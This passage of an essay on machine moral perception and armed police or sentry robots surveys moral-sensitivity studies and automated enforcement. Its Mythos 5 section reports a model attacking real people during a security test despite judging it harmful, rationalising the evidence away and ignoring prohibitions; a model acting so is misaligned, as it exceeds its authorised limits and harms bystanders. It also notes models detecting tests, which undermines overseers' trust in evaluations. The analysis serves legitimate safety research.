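In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested language models for moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out which features of a situation matter morally. They argue that most earlier tests used scenarios in which these features were already picked out for the model. A writer who says that a man "steals" from his neighbour, and leaves out the weather and the furniture, has already selected the morally relevant details.

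Two experiments each used 12 short stories. The stories in the first came from published research. The second used new stories from an unpublished collection, with morally loaded language removed and irrelevant details added around the relevant features. Members of the public and six language models listed the morally relevant features of each story, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified any further information they would want. Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

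The researchers used these choices to estimate a score, β, for each model, with the public's score set at 0. Under their statistical model, the probability that a model's answer beats the public's is 1 / (1 + e^(−β)). A score of 0.33 therefore means winning about 58 per cent of comparisons, and −0.35 means about 41 per cent. Converting the published scores this way gives the following results for identifying morally relevant features.

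| Model | Comparisons won against the public, published stories | Comparisons won against the public, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

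Four models beat the public on the published stories, but none did on the new ones. On the new stories, the models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, so their weakness was in noticing what mattered. This would be serious in a robot sentry, because nobody will point out relevant details to it, such as a man limping at the edge of the picture.

The reversal was modest and has several possible causes. The published stories may have been in the models' training data, in which case their early lead was partly memorisation. The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite the new stories, and GPT-4o was one of the three models that did not fall behind on them. In both experiments, the researchers used each model's first answer but chose the best of several human answers for each story. This set a high standard for the models, but it cannot by itself explain why they did worse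 in the second experiment.

Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task. Perhaps their training does not help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the people comparing the answers could not tell when one was better. The second possibility would weaken every result in the table. In addition, all the stories were about relations between individuals. Much newer models have since replaced all six tested.

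### Changes that should not matter

Four of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion a year later. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a set of 1,000 cases called MORPH-1K. The cases cover five kinds of moral concern, such as harm and loyalty, in four settings ranging from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders.

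Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, first in a clean version and then in versions with added noise, which was a short happy, sad or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated earlier conversation. None of this should change what matters morally, so a morally sensitive model should list much the same features every time. The test therefore needs no human judges or agreed list of correct answers.

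To compare two lists, the researchers used software that turns text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For each feature in one list, they found the closest match in the other and then averaged the results. If the features have vectors a₁ to aₙ in one list and b₁ to bₘ in the other, the similarity is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(aᵢ, bⱼ).

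A score of 1 would mean that every feature had a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases also score well above zero because they use similar vocabulary. The researchers measured this background level for each model and found that it ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. Average scores for clean and noisy versions of the same case ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every model scored clearly above its own background level under every kind of noise. A very small, older model scored close to or below the background level in several conditions, which suggests that the method can detect failure.

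The noise did often change how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly divided the same content into more or fewer items, but they accept that the similarity score may be too coarse to show a real moral change. This is a particular worry for the sentry. A list that includes "the soldier has surrendered" and one that includes "the soldier has not surrendered" could receive a high similarity score because they are about the same subject, although the sentry must hold fire in the first case and might be allowed to shoot in the second.

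A model can also give stable answers without any moral sensitivity. If it answered every case with "harm, fairness and consent", it would pass the test perfectly. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on earlier studies for evidence that models do well on clean cases.

The newer models are probably better than the ones in the 2025 experiments, but the results may differ mainly because of how the test cases were worded. In 2025, the researchers removed morally loaded words. The cases in MORPH-1K were selected using a dictionary that scores words for moral content, with low-scoring cases rejected and the clearest examples in each category favoured. Adding details to these cases made moral words a smaller share of the text but left the original case intact. A model can find the word "betrayed" among irrelevant details more easily than it can recognise a betrayal that isn't described as one.

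The two tests also measure success differently. A model that overlooked the same important feature in both versions of a case would score well for consistency but compare badly with a person who noticed it. MORPH-1K therefore shows that current models are hard to distract from moral features that someone has described clearly. It is much weaker evidence that they would find those features in a scene nobody has described, as the sentry must.

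### Changes that people respond to

A sentry that ignored irrelevant details would still be dangerous if it also ignored relevant ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested whether 22 models changed their decisions when the context changed. In each case, the model had to choose whether to break a moral rule. In one case, which is close to police work, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader.

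The researchers started with 302 cases and altered them in up to three ways: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. They presented each version 60 times, varying the wording of the question and the order of the options. The shift is the probability of breaking the rule in the changed case minus the probability in the original. If a model chose to kill the gang's leader in 20 per cent of trials when the hostages were strangers and 30 per cent when they were family, the shift would be 10 percentage points.

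In the original cases, 19 of the 22 models usually kept the rule. Almost all became more willing to break it after each kind of change to the context, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that kept the rule more firmly in the original cases shifted about as much as the others.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the cases. People's judgements shifted most when the victims were family (12.2 points), then when the suffering was vivid (10.5), and least when the benefits were explicit (8.3). But most models responded most strongly to explicit benefits. How often a model agreed with people on the original cases did not reliably predict whether it shifted in the same cases as they did. One small model agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original cases but matched their shifts in response to vivid suffering better than models that agreed with them more often.

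It is not obvious that models should respond to these changes as people do. The researchers chose the changes because psychologists had found that they influence people, which does not mean that they should. A parent may have special reasons to protect a child, but a police officer should not be more willing to shoot because the hostages are relatives. Describing screams in more detail may tell the reader how badly the hostages are suffering, but it does not make them suffer more. The results therefore show that models respond to context, but not whether they respond as they should.

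The researchers also found a pattern in a model's internal activity that correlated with sensitivity to context. They made the model more or less sensitive by strengthening or weakening that pattern. A manufacturer could use this method to make a patrol robot less partial, but an owner could also use it to make the robot less responsive to suffering. An official who approves a robot therefore needs some assurance that nobody will alter it afterwards.

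These findings do not contradict those from MORPH-1K, because one test measures which features a model lists and the other measures what it chooses. A model could list the same features in two versions of a case and weigh them differently. An official would want a test to include both changes that should affect the decision and changes that should not. For example, testers could show the sentry a soldier walking towards it with a rifle, then change the colour of his scarf in one version and have him hold the rifle over his head by the barrel in another. The sentry's decision should stay the same in the first version and change in the second. The test needs both versions because a sentry that never fires would pass only the first, and one that changes its decision whenever any detail changes would pass only the second.

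### From descriptions to cameras

All of these tests used situations that people had already described in words. A robot sentry starts with video, and there has been less research on whether software can find moral content in images. In *MoralNet*, Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025) trained an image-recognition network on photographs that people had rated for moral content. The network had to sort each photograph into one of ten categories, such as care, harm, fairness and cheating.

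MoralNet agreed with most raters on the category of 27.4 per cent of 589 new photographs. Random guessing among ten categories would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so the photographs clearly contained usable information. But a simpler program that received only a list of the objects probably in the picture scored 23.6 per cent, about 22 fewer photographs. Much of MoralNet's success may therefore have come from recognising objects that tend to appear in certain kinds of scene, which is what Miller means by a non-moral proxy.

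The researchers also scanned the brains of 30 people as they looked at 120 of the photographs. Activity in the visual part of the brain differed between the moral categories and partly predicted the activity in MoralNet's last layer. This fits the view that people also recognise moral properties through visible features. But the objects in the photographs could produce much of the match between brain activity and MoralNet, so the match does not show that MoralNet recognised anything moral.

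MoralNet is a modified version of AlexNet, a network from 2012, so its score is weak evidence of what the best current systems can do. Newer models can describe a photograph in sentences and then reason about the description. This makes them more flexible, but it also adds a step that can fail. Suppose that when someone tries to surrender, a robot sentry describes the attempt correctly 90 per cent of the time. Given a correct description, it judges that it must not fire 99 per cent of the time, and it acts on that judgement 95 per cent of the time. If it fires whenever a step fails, it spares 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 85 per cent, of the people who try to surrender. A written test would measure only the sentry's judgement, and the sentry would score 99 per cent.

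Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, comes closer to what a robot has to do. It tests whether models that control robots can recognise undesirable or dangerous situations, which its designers based on images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. The benchmark is useful for robots in kitchens or hospital wards, where they should hardly ever hurt anyone and can usually refuse a doubtful order safely.

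An armed robot needs a different test, because its job includes harming some people. A model that refused every order to shoot would look very safe on a test of household accidents but would be useless as a sentry. If its makers then trained it to shoot when ordered, its earlier score would no longer be good evidence of its caution. They would have to test it again on tasks that involve the weapon, including both people it should shoot and people it should not.

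### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

A robot may describe and judge a scene correctly but still do the wrong thing. The clearest evidence of this comes from software rather than robots. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

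Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no connection to the internet. They went back to a point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test, or that the model was operating on the real internet. Then they let the model continue its task. Separately, they asked it directly about the target and what the test allowed.

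After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the test. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap in three models, including Mythos 5. The researchers had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so the attack rates are not those of ordinary use.

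The gap between how the models answered the direct question and how they acted may partly be a failure of moral sensitivity, and not only a failure to act on a judgement. Across the models, the written reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that included an attack. The direct question may have pointed out the feature that mattered, as a tidy moral story does, but nobody pointed it out during the long and difficult task.

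When the subject did come up, Mythos 5 often found a bad reason to dismiss it. For example, it took signs that the target used AI tools as evidence that the target was an AI, although many people use them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, which means reaching the conclusion the task requires instead of following the evidence. A sentry with orders to hold a trench might similarly dismiss a white flag as a trick.

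Sixteen pieces of evidence about a real person did not reduce the attacks, but explicitly telling the model not to attack prevented them in 22 of 25 runs. Miller would expect this of a machine that follows rules without responding to the moral reasons behind them. The instruction may also have worked by drawing the model's attention to the harm, so the result does not prove Miller right. It does suggest that officials should rely more on firm prohibitions than on a model to work out from the facts that it should stop. Even so, a sentry that disobeyed such a prohibition 12 per cent of the time would be far too dangerous to use.

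A model that acts against its own moral judgement may still have moral concepts, since people also act this way. A soldier who shoots a prisoner in anger may agree the next morning that it was wrong, and nobody would conclude that he lacks the concept of wrongness. But Miller also argues that whoever fills the role must act because of the moral property, and Mythos 5 plainly failed to do that here.

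One of the seven models, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The researchers think this may be partly because its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Staged trials of robots could have the same problem. A robot sentry might behave well because it detects blank ammunition or oddly calm actors, then behave differently at a real trench. Testers can reduce this risk by making trials more realistic and by checking whether the robot behaves worse when there are fewer signs of a test.

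### Moral recognition or a richer proxy

Semler's standard is how well someone uses a concept. If a future model passed all these tests, with images as well as text, and acted on its judgements, there would be a strong case by that standard that it recognises surrender and innocence. Someone who thinks moral concepts require feeling would disagree, and no test of behaviour could persuade them.

The philosopher Jacob Sparks rejects the claim in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, arguing that predicting what people would call wrong is different from judging that something is wrong. Someone who makes moral judgements can step back from any goal or description and ask whether it would be right to act on it, even when everybody around them approves. A machine that only predicts human opinion cannot do this, and it would preserve the mistakes of the period its training data came from. Sparks sees no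 reason to think that a machine capable of real moral judgement is impossible, but says that nobody yet knows how to build one.

The objection that language models merely predict human opinion is clearer than the complaint that they only learn correlations, because it can be tested. A model that merely predicts opinion should fail where human opinion is wrong or where people have written little, whereas one that recognises moral properties should sometimes do better than its sources, as Tolstoy did when he gave up his theory about executions.

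Researchers could test whether a language model only repeats the opinions it was trained on. They could train one solely on writing from a society that accepted some serious injustice, leaving out the writing of critics and victims, and then give it detailed facts about how the victims lived. If the model objected, and gave reasons absent from its training data, it would be hard to say that it was only repeating opinion. If it did not object, that would be weaker evidence that it was only repeating opinion, since most people in such societies did not object either. The test would be difficult to run cleanly, because traces of the critics' arguments would probably survive in what their opponents wrote.

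Researchers could also look for evidence inside a model. Suppose the same internal pattern appeared when a model processed the word "surrender", footage of a soldier throwing down his rifle and a description of a chess player tipping over the king in defeat, and that weakening this pattern made the model stop treating the soldier as protected. This would suggest that a single concept guides the model's actions, rather than separate verbal habits. Sauter and Schirmer's adjustments show that changing internal activity can alter moral choices, but not that models have such a concept. Miller could still say that the pattern represents surrender as a fact but not as a reason to hold fire. To answer this objection, researchers would have to show that the model treats the surrender as counting against firing even when its orders and rewards favour an attack.

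A model's own explanations are much poorer evidence of its moral judgement. A model can learn from text to explain movingly why a robot sentry spared a wounded man, whether or not the explanation describes what caused the robot to hold fire. Such an explanation would still impress observers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how readily people infer a mind from fluent language, a tendency that researchers noticed decades ago in users of the simple chatbot ELIZA.

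An official can use both readings without deciding between them, because they point to different risks. If the sentry relies on a rich proxy learned from text, it should cope well with surrenders that people have often described. It might do better than a simple detector of white flags, since it could read a cardboard sign like the one Russian soldiers held up to a Ukrainian robot. It would be least reliable with an improvised surrender like the one near Bakhmut. Staged trials should therefore introduce improvised signals partway through a long mission, when the sentry has a strong reason to keep firing and nobody asks it whether the man in front of it has surrendered.

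## Police discretion and the use of force in peacetime

A patrol robot has a wider job than a robot sentry, which would be doing most of its job if it never fired at the wrong person. Most police decisions have nothing to do with shooting, and often the choice is whether to do anything at all. An officer who finds a man drinking in a park where drinking is illegal can fine him, warn him, ask whether he has somewhere to sleep, or walk on. She may have to justify a fine to a court, and she may also have to justify walking on if he freezes to death that night.

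Besides identifying threats, a police officer must therefore choose whether to enforce the law, give a warning, wait or use force, and then answer for that choice.

### What makes someone a police officer

Miller thinks robots can do tasks in a police force but cannot be police officers. Miller defines an organisation as a structure through which people pursue shared ends, which may be good, bad or neither, in roles defined by tasks. Robots could fill simple organisational roles, such as moving and storing furniture in a warehouse while adjusting to one another and to small changes. An institution also has a moral purpose, such as providing security or education, and its roles carry rights and duties. For example, a police officer's right to arrest offenders comes partly from the community's need for security. Moral principles that apply to everyone, such as the one against taking innocent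 life, limit how the officer may use that right.

Authority differs from control in police roles. A police chief has authority over a constable, which means the chief may rightly give certain orders and the constable has a duty to follow them. An operator controls a robot more the way a driver controls a car. Miller argues that a robot without moral duties cannot have the institutional duties that depend on them, so nobody can have authority over it in this sense. Nor can it be accountable, because only the people who design, own and operate it can morally justify its actions to others.

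A speed camera fits this account well. It photographs a car and starts the process that ends in a fine, but nobody thinks it is an officer. The police force fines the driver, who can dispute the fine with them.

The account is less useful for deciding which tasks to give a robot. A police force could agree that the patrol robot is only equipment and still let it decide whom to shock. Miller would object that this task needs moral judgement, but that objection depends on whether robots can recognise moral properties and how good their proxies are. The account of roles does add a demand for someone who can answer for the decision. A robot running on a language model could produce a fluent justification for shocking a man, but it would have nothing to lose if the justification was bad. An officer could lose her job or go to prison, and she knows this before she acts. A police force can partly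 meet the demand by naming a person who will answer for everything the robot does, provided that this person had a real say in how it behaves.

### Judgements that resist formulas

The second obstacle Miller sees to finding good proxies is the need for discretion. Even where a rule is clear, the right thing to do may be to ignore it or find a loophole. Many situations that call for discretion never recur, or recur with differences that matter, so Miller doubts that any formula could cover them.

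Miller's most detailed example is the 1994 trial of Robert Black, a British delivery driver. In 1990 Black abducted a six-year-old girl, and police caught him with her in his van. He became the main suspect in the murders of three other girls, but there was no forensic evidence and he refused to talk about them. None of the murder cases was strong enough on its own for a conviction. Because the method was so similar, the court let the prosecution present the murders as a series and compare them with the abduction, and the jury convicted him of all three. Miller says no British court had made such a decision before, so software trained on past verdicts would have predicted an acquittal.

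This shows that past verdicts are a poor guide to an unusual case. A machine could still reach the judge's decision without a precedent if it could follow the general reason behind it, which is that three crimes with the same distinctive method are better evidence together than apart. But the judge had months to decide and heard lawyers on both sides, while an officer on the street may have only a few seconds and nobody to argue with.

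Discretion also matters in more ordinary cases. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, quote Plato's view that people and their actions vary too much for any simple law to be best for everyone. They give the example of a man under a restraining order whose only way home is over a bridge inside the area he must avoid. Many legal systems recognise a defence of necessity for people who break a law to prevent something worse, but legislators cannot list in advance every situation that might qualify. Legislators also tend to set penalties on the assumption that officers will catch only some offenders and let others off. A machine that caught everyone would make the same law much harsher without a vote to change it.

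Hartzog and colleagues go further and argue that a society needs some lawbreaking. Martin Luther King and Gandhi broke laws to show that those laws were unjust, and perfect enforcement might have made this impossible. This objection applies to machines that prevent offences or punish all of them, so a police force could avoid it by using few machines, but the point about penalties applies even to a single speed camera.

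### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

Speeding looks like the easiest offence to police automatically, because a driver who exceeds the limit is guilty whatever they intended or knew. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues tested how easy it is in an experiment they presented in 2013. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that they asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find speeding offences in the record of an hour-long commute and issue mock tickets.

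Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes the experiment's design in more detail. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy. They had two weeks to write their programs, using real speed data from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and a realistic set of speed limits for the route. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and another its intent. The third group received a detailed written specification, checked by a computer scientist and a lawyer, and a spoken briefing on it.

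The number of tickets ranged from none at all to one for each sensor reading above the speed limit. Hartzog and colleagues say that a typical driver could have received more than 500 tickets in the one-hour trip. On an ordinary day, that route had at most two police cars, and often none.

An imagined trip shows how one speed limit can produce such different totals. The car's computer records its speed once a second. The car is above the limit for a total of 540 seconds, across 12 stretches of road. It exceeds the limit by more than 5 miles per hour in two of those stretches, and never by more than 10.

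| What the program counts as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above the limit | 540 |
| Each continuous stretch above the limit | 12 |
| Each stretch more than 5 mph above the limit | 2 |
| Each trip on which the car goes above the limit | 1 |
| Each stretch more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

These programs all measure speed correctly, but they differ in what they count as a single offence and how much speeding they overlook. The law never had to specify either, because an officer with a speed gun takes one reading and usually ignores the first 5 or 10 miles per hour. Such tolerance was reasonable in the experiment too, because the car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even when the driver had set the cruise control exactly to it.

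Part of the variation among the programmers came from their instructions. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) attributes it to the difference between following the letter of the law and following its intent, so programmers given the same instructions would presumably have disagreed less. They were also students without legal training. The researchers thought that careful specification and rigorous testing could limit the variation. For speeding, then, the experiment better supports deciding these details in public than keeping computers out of enforcement. The programmers made choices that belong to a legislature, and the drivers would never have known who made them.

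Rules for the use of force are harder to specify than rules for speeding. A legislature can decide that driving above the limit for two minutes counts as one offence. To define an imminent threat as precisely for a patrol robot, it would have to specify how near a man with a knife must be, how fast he must be moving and which way he must be facing. Any such thresholds would allow force against some harmless people and forbid it against some dangerous ones.

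Practical Ethics distinguishes two complaints about automated law: that the program gets the facts wrong, and that it gets them right but somebody ought to show leniency. Better sensors help only with the first. Hartzog told Ars Technica that there is "law on the books and law on the street", and that automation requires all enforcement decisions to be made before the event. This is less true of robots that run on language models, which can consider a driver's explanation. But these robots would lose some of the consistency that makes automation attractive. Two parents driving to hospital might be treated differently because one explained the emergency better.

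### Bias and the case for automatic enforcement

Human officers already treat people differently, often for worse reasons. A study in *Science* compared police speeding tickets in Florida with phone location data from drivers for the taxi-hailing company Lyft between 2017 and 2020. According to the Ford School's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), police were 33 per cent more likely to cite minority drivers for speeding than white drivers and fined them 34 per cent more, although the researchers found no difference in how the two groups drove.

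Earlier research had struggled to show this because nobody knew what drivers had been doing before an officer stopped them, whereas here the phones recorded it. The two groups also had similar rates of accidents and reoffending, which counts against the idea that officers were using race to predict who was dangerous. The study covers only about 1,400 citations, and Lyft drivers have unusually strong reasons to drive carefully, so the exact percentages may not hold for other drivers. But it is good evidence that some officers use their discretion to treat people unfairly. The researchers suggest that speed cameras in suitable places could help.

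Gipson Rankin, Moses and Powers (2024), in *Automated Stategraft*, argue that American cities have used automated traffic enforcement to fill budget gaps and that Black communities increasingly bear the cost. A traffic camera treats every passing car alike, but officials choose which streets get cameras. Automation moves discretion from many officers to a few officials. That makes bias easier to find, since anyone can map the cameras, but a biased decision about where to put them affects everyone who drives there.

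The philosopher MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that the rule of law requires people to automate as much law as they can. The rule of law is meant to put everyone under the same principles, applied impartially, but human officials are biased, get tired and give in to temptation. Engineers could build machines without these failings. The engineers would have failings of their own, but unlike an officer deciding whether to shoot, they could work without pressure and have colleagues, judges and interest groups check the results.

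MacIntosh also argues from the division of labour in legal institutions. Legislators make laws, police officers arrest people who seem to have broken them, and judges decide who is guilty. None of them has to master all of law or morality, so a robot would not have to either. It would only have to do its own job at least as well as a fallible human. This is a fair answer to the objection that robots should be kept out of policing until they have the wisdom of an ideal judge. It is less persuasive about patrol officers, because their job includes deciding when not to involve the courts, for instance by taking a drunk teenager home instead of charging her.

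A critic could say that law is not a set of clear rules. MacIntosh distinguishes a rote conception of law, on which officials apply unambiguous rules literally, from a deliberative one, on which they argue about what ambiguous rules mean and where they apply. Rote law would be easy to automate. Even on the deliberative conception, machines could handle the nearly unambiguous parts, such as parking fines. For the rest, MacIntosh imagines a machine that picks at random among the interpretations the two sides put forward in a court case, searches past cases for an argument that supports its pick, and keeps trying until it finds one. Its verdicts might seem perfectly reasonable if nobody knew how it worked. Since law is never more than good enough, MacIntosh concludes that machines could produce law that meets that standard.

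The random machine undermines MacIntosh's original case for automation. If two people did the same thing and the machine convicted one and acquitted the other, it would not have applied the same principles to both. Human judges are also inconsistent, but that was supposed to be the reason for replacing them. A verdict that merely seems reasonable is also worth less once the defendant learns that the machine chose it before producing reasons for it.

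More importantly for the patrol robot, MacIntosh concedes that understanding law includes knowing that people should sometimes break it, and that other laws do not always say when. A robot that blindly obeyed every law would therefore not fully understand law, and it would need to take part in moral life to take a full part in legal life. Miller agrees with this, but the two disagree about whether a machine could ever take part in moral life. MacIntosh thinks it might.

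Together, these arguments favour automating the enforcement of offences that officials can define precisely and that carry small penalties, provided people can appeal. Speeding qualifies if the rules and camera locations are public. The arguments do not favour letting a patrol robot decide when to use force, because a mistake may be fatal and an appeal would then come too late.

### Force against people the police must protect

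The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* contrasts the law of war, which leaves room for "categorical killing", with human rights law, which requires the use of force to be justified by what the particular person is doing. A commander can program the sentry to fire at enemy soldiers who enter an area, but no police chief could lawfully program the patrol robot to fire at people with knives, however well it recognised knives.

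Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, gave a reason for this difference in 2014. In remarks that JURIST quotes, he said that questions about armed drones and autonomous systems become more pressing in ordinary policing, because the state's relationship with people under its protection is very different from its relationship with wartime enemies. The man with the knife is one of the people the police exist to protect, so an officer who has to hurt him to save someone else has still failed to protect him.

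Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) reports that Heyns told a United Nations committee that when officers are less personally involved in using force, it becomes unclear who is responsible if something goes wrong. Heyns also warned about the label "less lethal". Rubber bullets, tear gas and water cannon have killed people, and officers who use a weapon with that label may not stop to consider whether the force is excessive. The warning applies to a robot with an electroshock weapon, since its designers might set a lower standard of evidence for using the shock than for firing a gun. A shock that a healthy young man survives can kill someone who has a weak heart or is standing at the top of a flight of stairs.

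Programming the robot to follow national law would not solve all of this. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police use of force into line with international standards. Where those laws are too permissive, a robot that obeyed them perfectly could kill people whom the international standards protect. A human officer might also kill them, but could choose not to.

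Peter Asaro extended the case against killing by machine to police robots in a 2016 paper. Engineers might get a robot to recognise raised hands, but Asaro thinks the legal standards for police use of force involve many subtler judgements, such as what someone intends, whether they have understood an order and what else might calm them down. He also argues that public morality and human dignity require people, not machines, to make life-and-death decisions, and that the law should make this explicit. MacIntosh replies that what matters is whether morality controls the decision, and that a well-designed machine might ensure this better than a frightened or angry person would. This is a good reply to the argument from dignity, but it does not address the point about subtle judgements, and MacIntosh concedes that perceiving a situation is harder to automate than reasoning about it.

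The best argument for police robots, as for robot sentries facing a possible fake surrender, is that they have no life to defend. An officer may shoot to save her own life, but a man who runs at a patrol robot with a knife threatens only a machine, and the robot can let him stab it. Using robots would eliminate many of the situations in which police officers lawfully shoot people, along with many of the mistakes officers make because they are afraid.

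A police force that did not use force to protect its robots would lose some of them. Hartzog and colleagues expect people to attack machines more readily than officers, and describe German activists who made a game of destroying surveillance cameras. Letting a robot be attacked is riskier if it carries a gun, because the attacker might take the gun. The advantage of not having to use force in self-defence is therefore greatest for a robot without a gun. This advantage does not depend on autonomy, since an officer who steers a robot from a van is just as safe from a knife attack.

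### What police have done with robots

The best-known killing by a police robot took place in Dallas in July 2016, after a gunman killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, police attached an explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and set off the charge. Officers decided whom to kill and when, and the robot had no autonomy, so the case provides no evidence about what robots can recognise.

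The police killing of a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot shows how a robot can change what counts as necessary. The police chief defended the decision by saying that the alternatives would have put officers in grave danger. Yet a robot that can carry a bomb to someone can often carry a telephone or a camera instead, without anyone having to stand within range. The gunman had also said that he had planted bombs, which made waiting riskier. Whether the killing was necessary depends on how seriously the police could take that threat, which the robot did not affect.

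San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use remotely controlled robots to kill in extreme cases. It reversed the decision a week later, after protests. An officer would have made every decision, so the objections give a little support to Sparrow's claim that many people find killing by robot disrespectful in itself. But people may equally have distrusted the police, or feared that they would start using the robots in less extreme cases.

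In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, reportedly flagged a pupil's crisp packet as a gun. Armed officers arrived, pointed guns at him and handcuffed him before they found out what it was. The school's security staff had reportedly checked the alert and cancelled it, but the message did not reach everyone in time. Guns are so rare among pupils that even a good detector will produce many false alarms. The officers could search the boy and discover the mistake, but an armed robot relying on the same detector would have had no independent check unless someone had built one in.

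Police robots in 2026 still mostly watch, carry things and handle bombs. Many American police departments send drones to emergency calls ahead of their officers. Even a robot that only watches raises problems. The K5, a patrol robot that Hartzog and colleagues describe, weighed about 300 pounds, could scan 1,500 number plates a minute and was meant to alert police to possible trouble. An officer on foot notices a few people who behave oddly, but a robot like the K5 checks everyone. Miller argues that in a liberal democracy the state has no right to look for evidence against people who have done nothing to arouse suspicion.

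### A man with a bread knife

Suppose the patrol robot comes across a man of about seventy outside a closed bakery at six in the morning. He is wearing a coat over his pyjamas, holding a bread knife, pacing and talking to himself. A woman is waiting at a bus stop 15 metres away. The man has dementia and has come to open the bakery, which he used to own.

The robot correctly detects a knife, so a better detector would not help. In many places it is an offence to carry such a knife in the street without a good reason, and a program that applied the law literally would begin an arrest. Most officers would notice the pyjamas and start thinking about how to get him home. A robot running on a language model might notice them too, but it would have to pick them out from everything else in the picture without being told to look for them.

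If a police robot orders a man to drop a knife and he keeps walking, he may be defying the order, or he may be deaf or not realise that the robot is talking to him. People are often bad at telling these apart. Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, describes how observers have long misread autistic people's movements and expressions as meaningless symptoms, including in encounters with the police, and thinks that disabled and elderly people are misread in similar ways. A robot trained on recordings of past encounters, with officers' reports as the correct answers, would learn to repeat the officers' misreadings.

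van Grunsven also thinks that people can learn to see someone better, as the parent of an autistic child gradually learns what the child's gestures mean. This takes continual adjustment to the person, because anyone who settles on a fixed picture of him has already begun to misread him. The patrol robot should therefore treat "armed man ignoring orders" as a guess. It could lower its voice, switch off its flashing lights and ask him what he is doing. If he says that the bread is late, that is worth more than anything the camera has recorded. It can also keep trying for an hour, which a tired officer at the end of a night shift might not.

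Suppose a man walks straight towards a police robot, holding a knife in front of him. A human officer might reasonably fear for her life, and a court might accept that she had to shoot. The robot has no life to protect, so it can back away or stand still, and it should not use either of its weapons. It could do clearly better than an officer here without understanding anything about the man, as long as its makers have programmed it not to use force to defend itself.

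Then he turns towards the woman at the bus stop. He could reach her in about ten seconds walking, or three running. He may only want to ask her the time. The robot can call to her to move away and drive between them, which does no harm if he is peaceful and may be enough to protect her if he is not. A robot that does not need to avoid being stabbed has more options like these than an officer does.

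Suppose, however, that he gets past the robot and raises the knife beside her. He may be about to stab her, or he may be showing her the knife he uses to cut bread. The robot doesn't need to protect itself, but that no longer helps, because her life is at risk. It has to make the same judgement as an officer would, with less understanding of people. If it shocks him and he is harmless, he may fall and die, but if it waits and he is dangerous, she may die. Nobody has good evidence that any existing robot can tell whether he means to stab her, and an officer could easily get it wrong too.

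A police chief can avoid most of this by sending the robot out unarmed. It could still find the man, talk to him, stay between him and other people, and call an officer and an ambulance. In the rare case where only a weapon would have saved the woman, she would be worse off than with a reliable armed robot, but no worse off than if nobody else had been on the street, as is often the case at six in the morning. An armed robot could mistakenly shock or shoot someone in any of its other encounters in the city, and nearly all the people it meets are harmless.

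If the chief arms the robot anyway and it shocks the man, his daughter will want to know why. The robot can give her a complete recording, which is better than an officer's memory, but it can't tell her whether the shock was right, and being angry with it would be no use. If the chief had set it to shock anyone with a blade who ignored three orders and came within two metres of someone else, then the chief had already decided what would happen to every confused person in the city who met that description, so it is the chief who owes her an answer.

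## Leaving the moral judgement to a human

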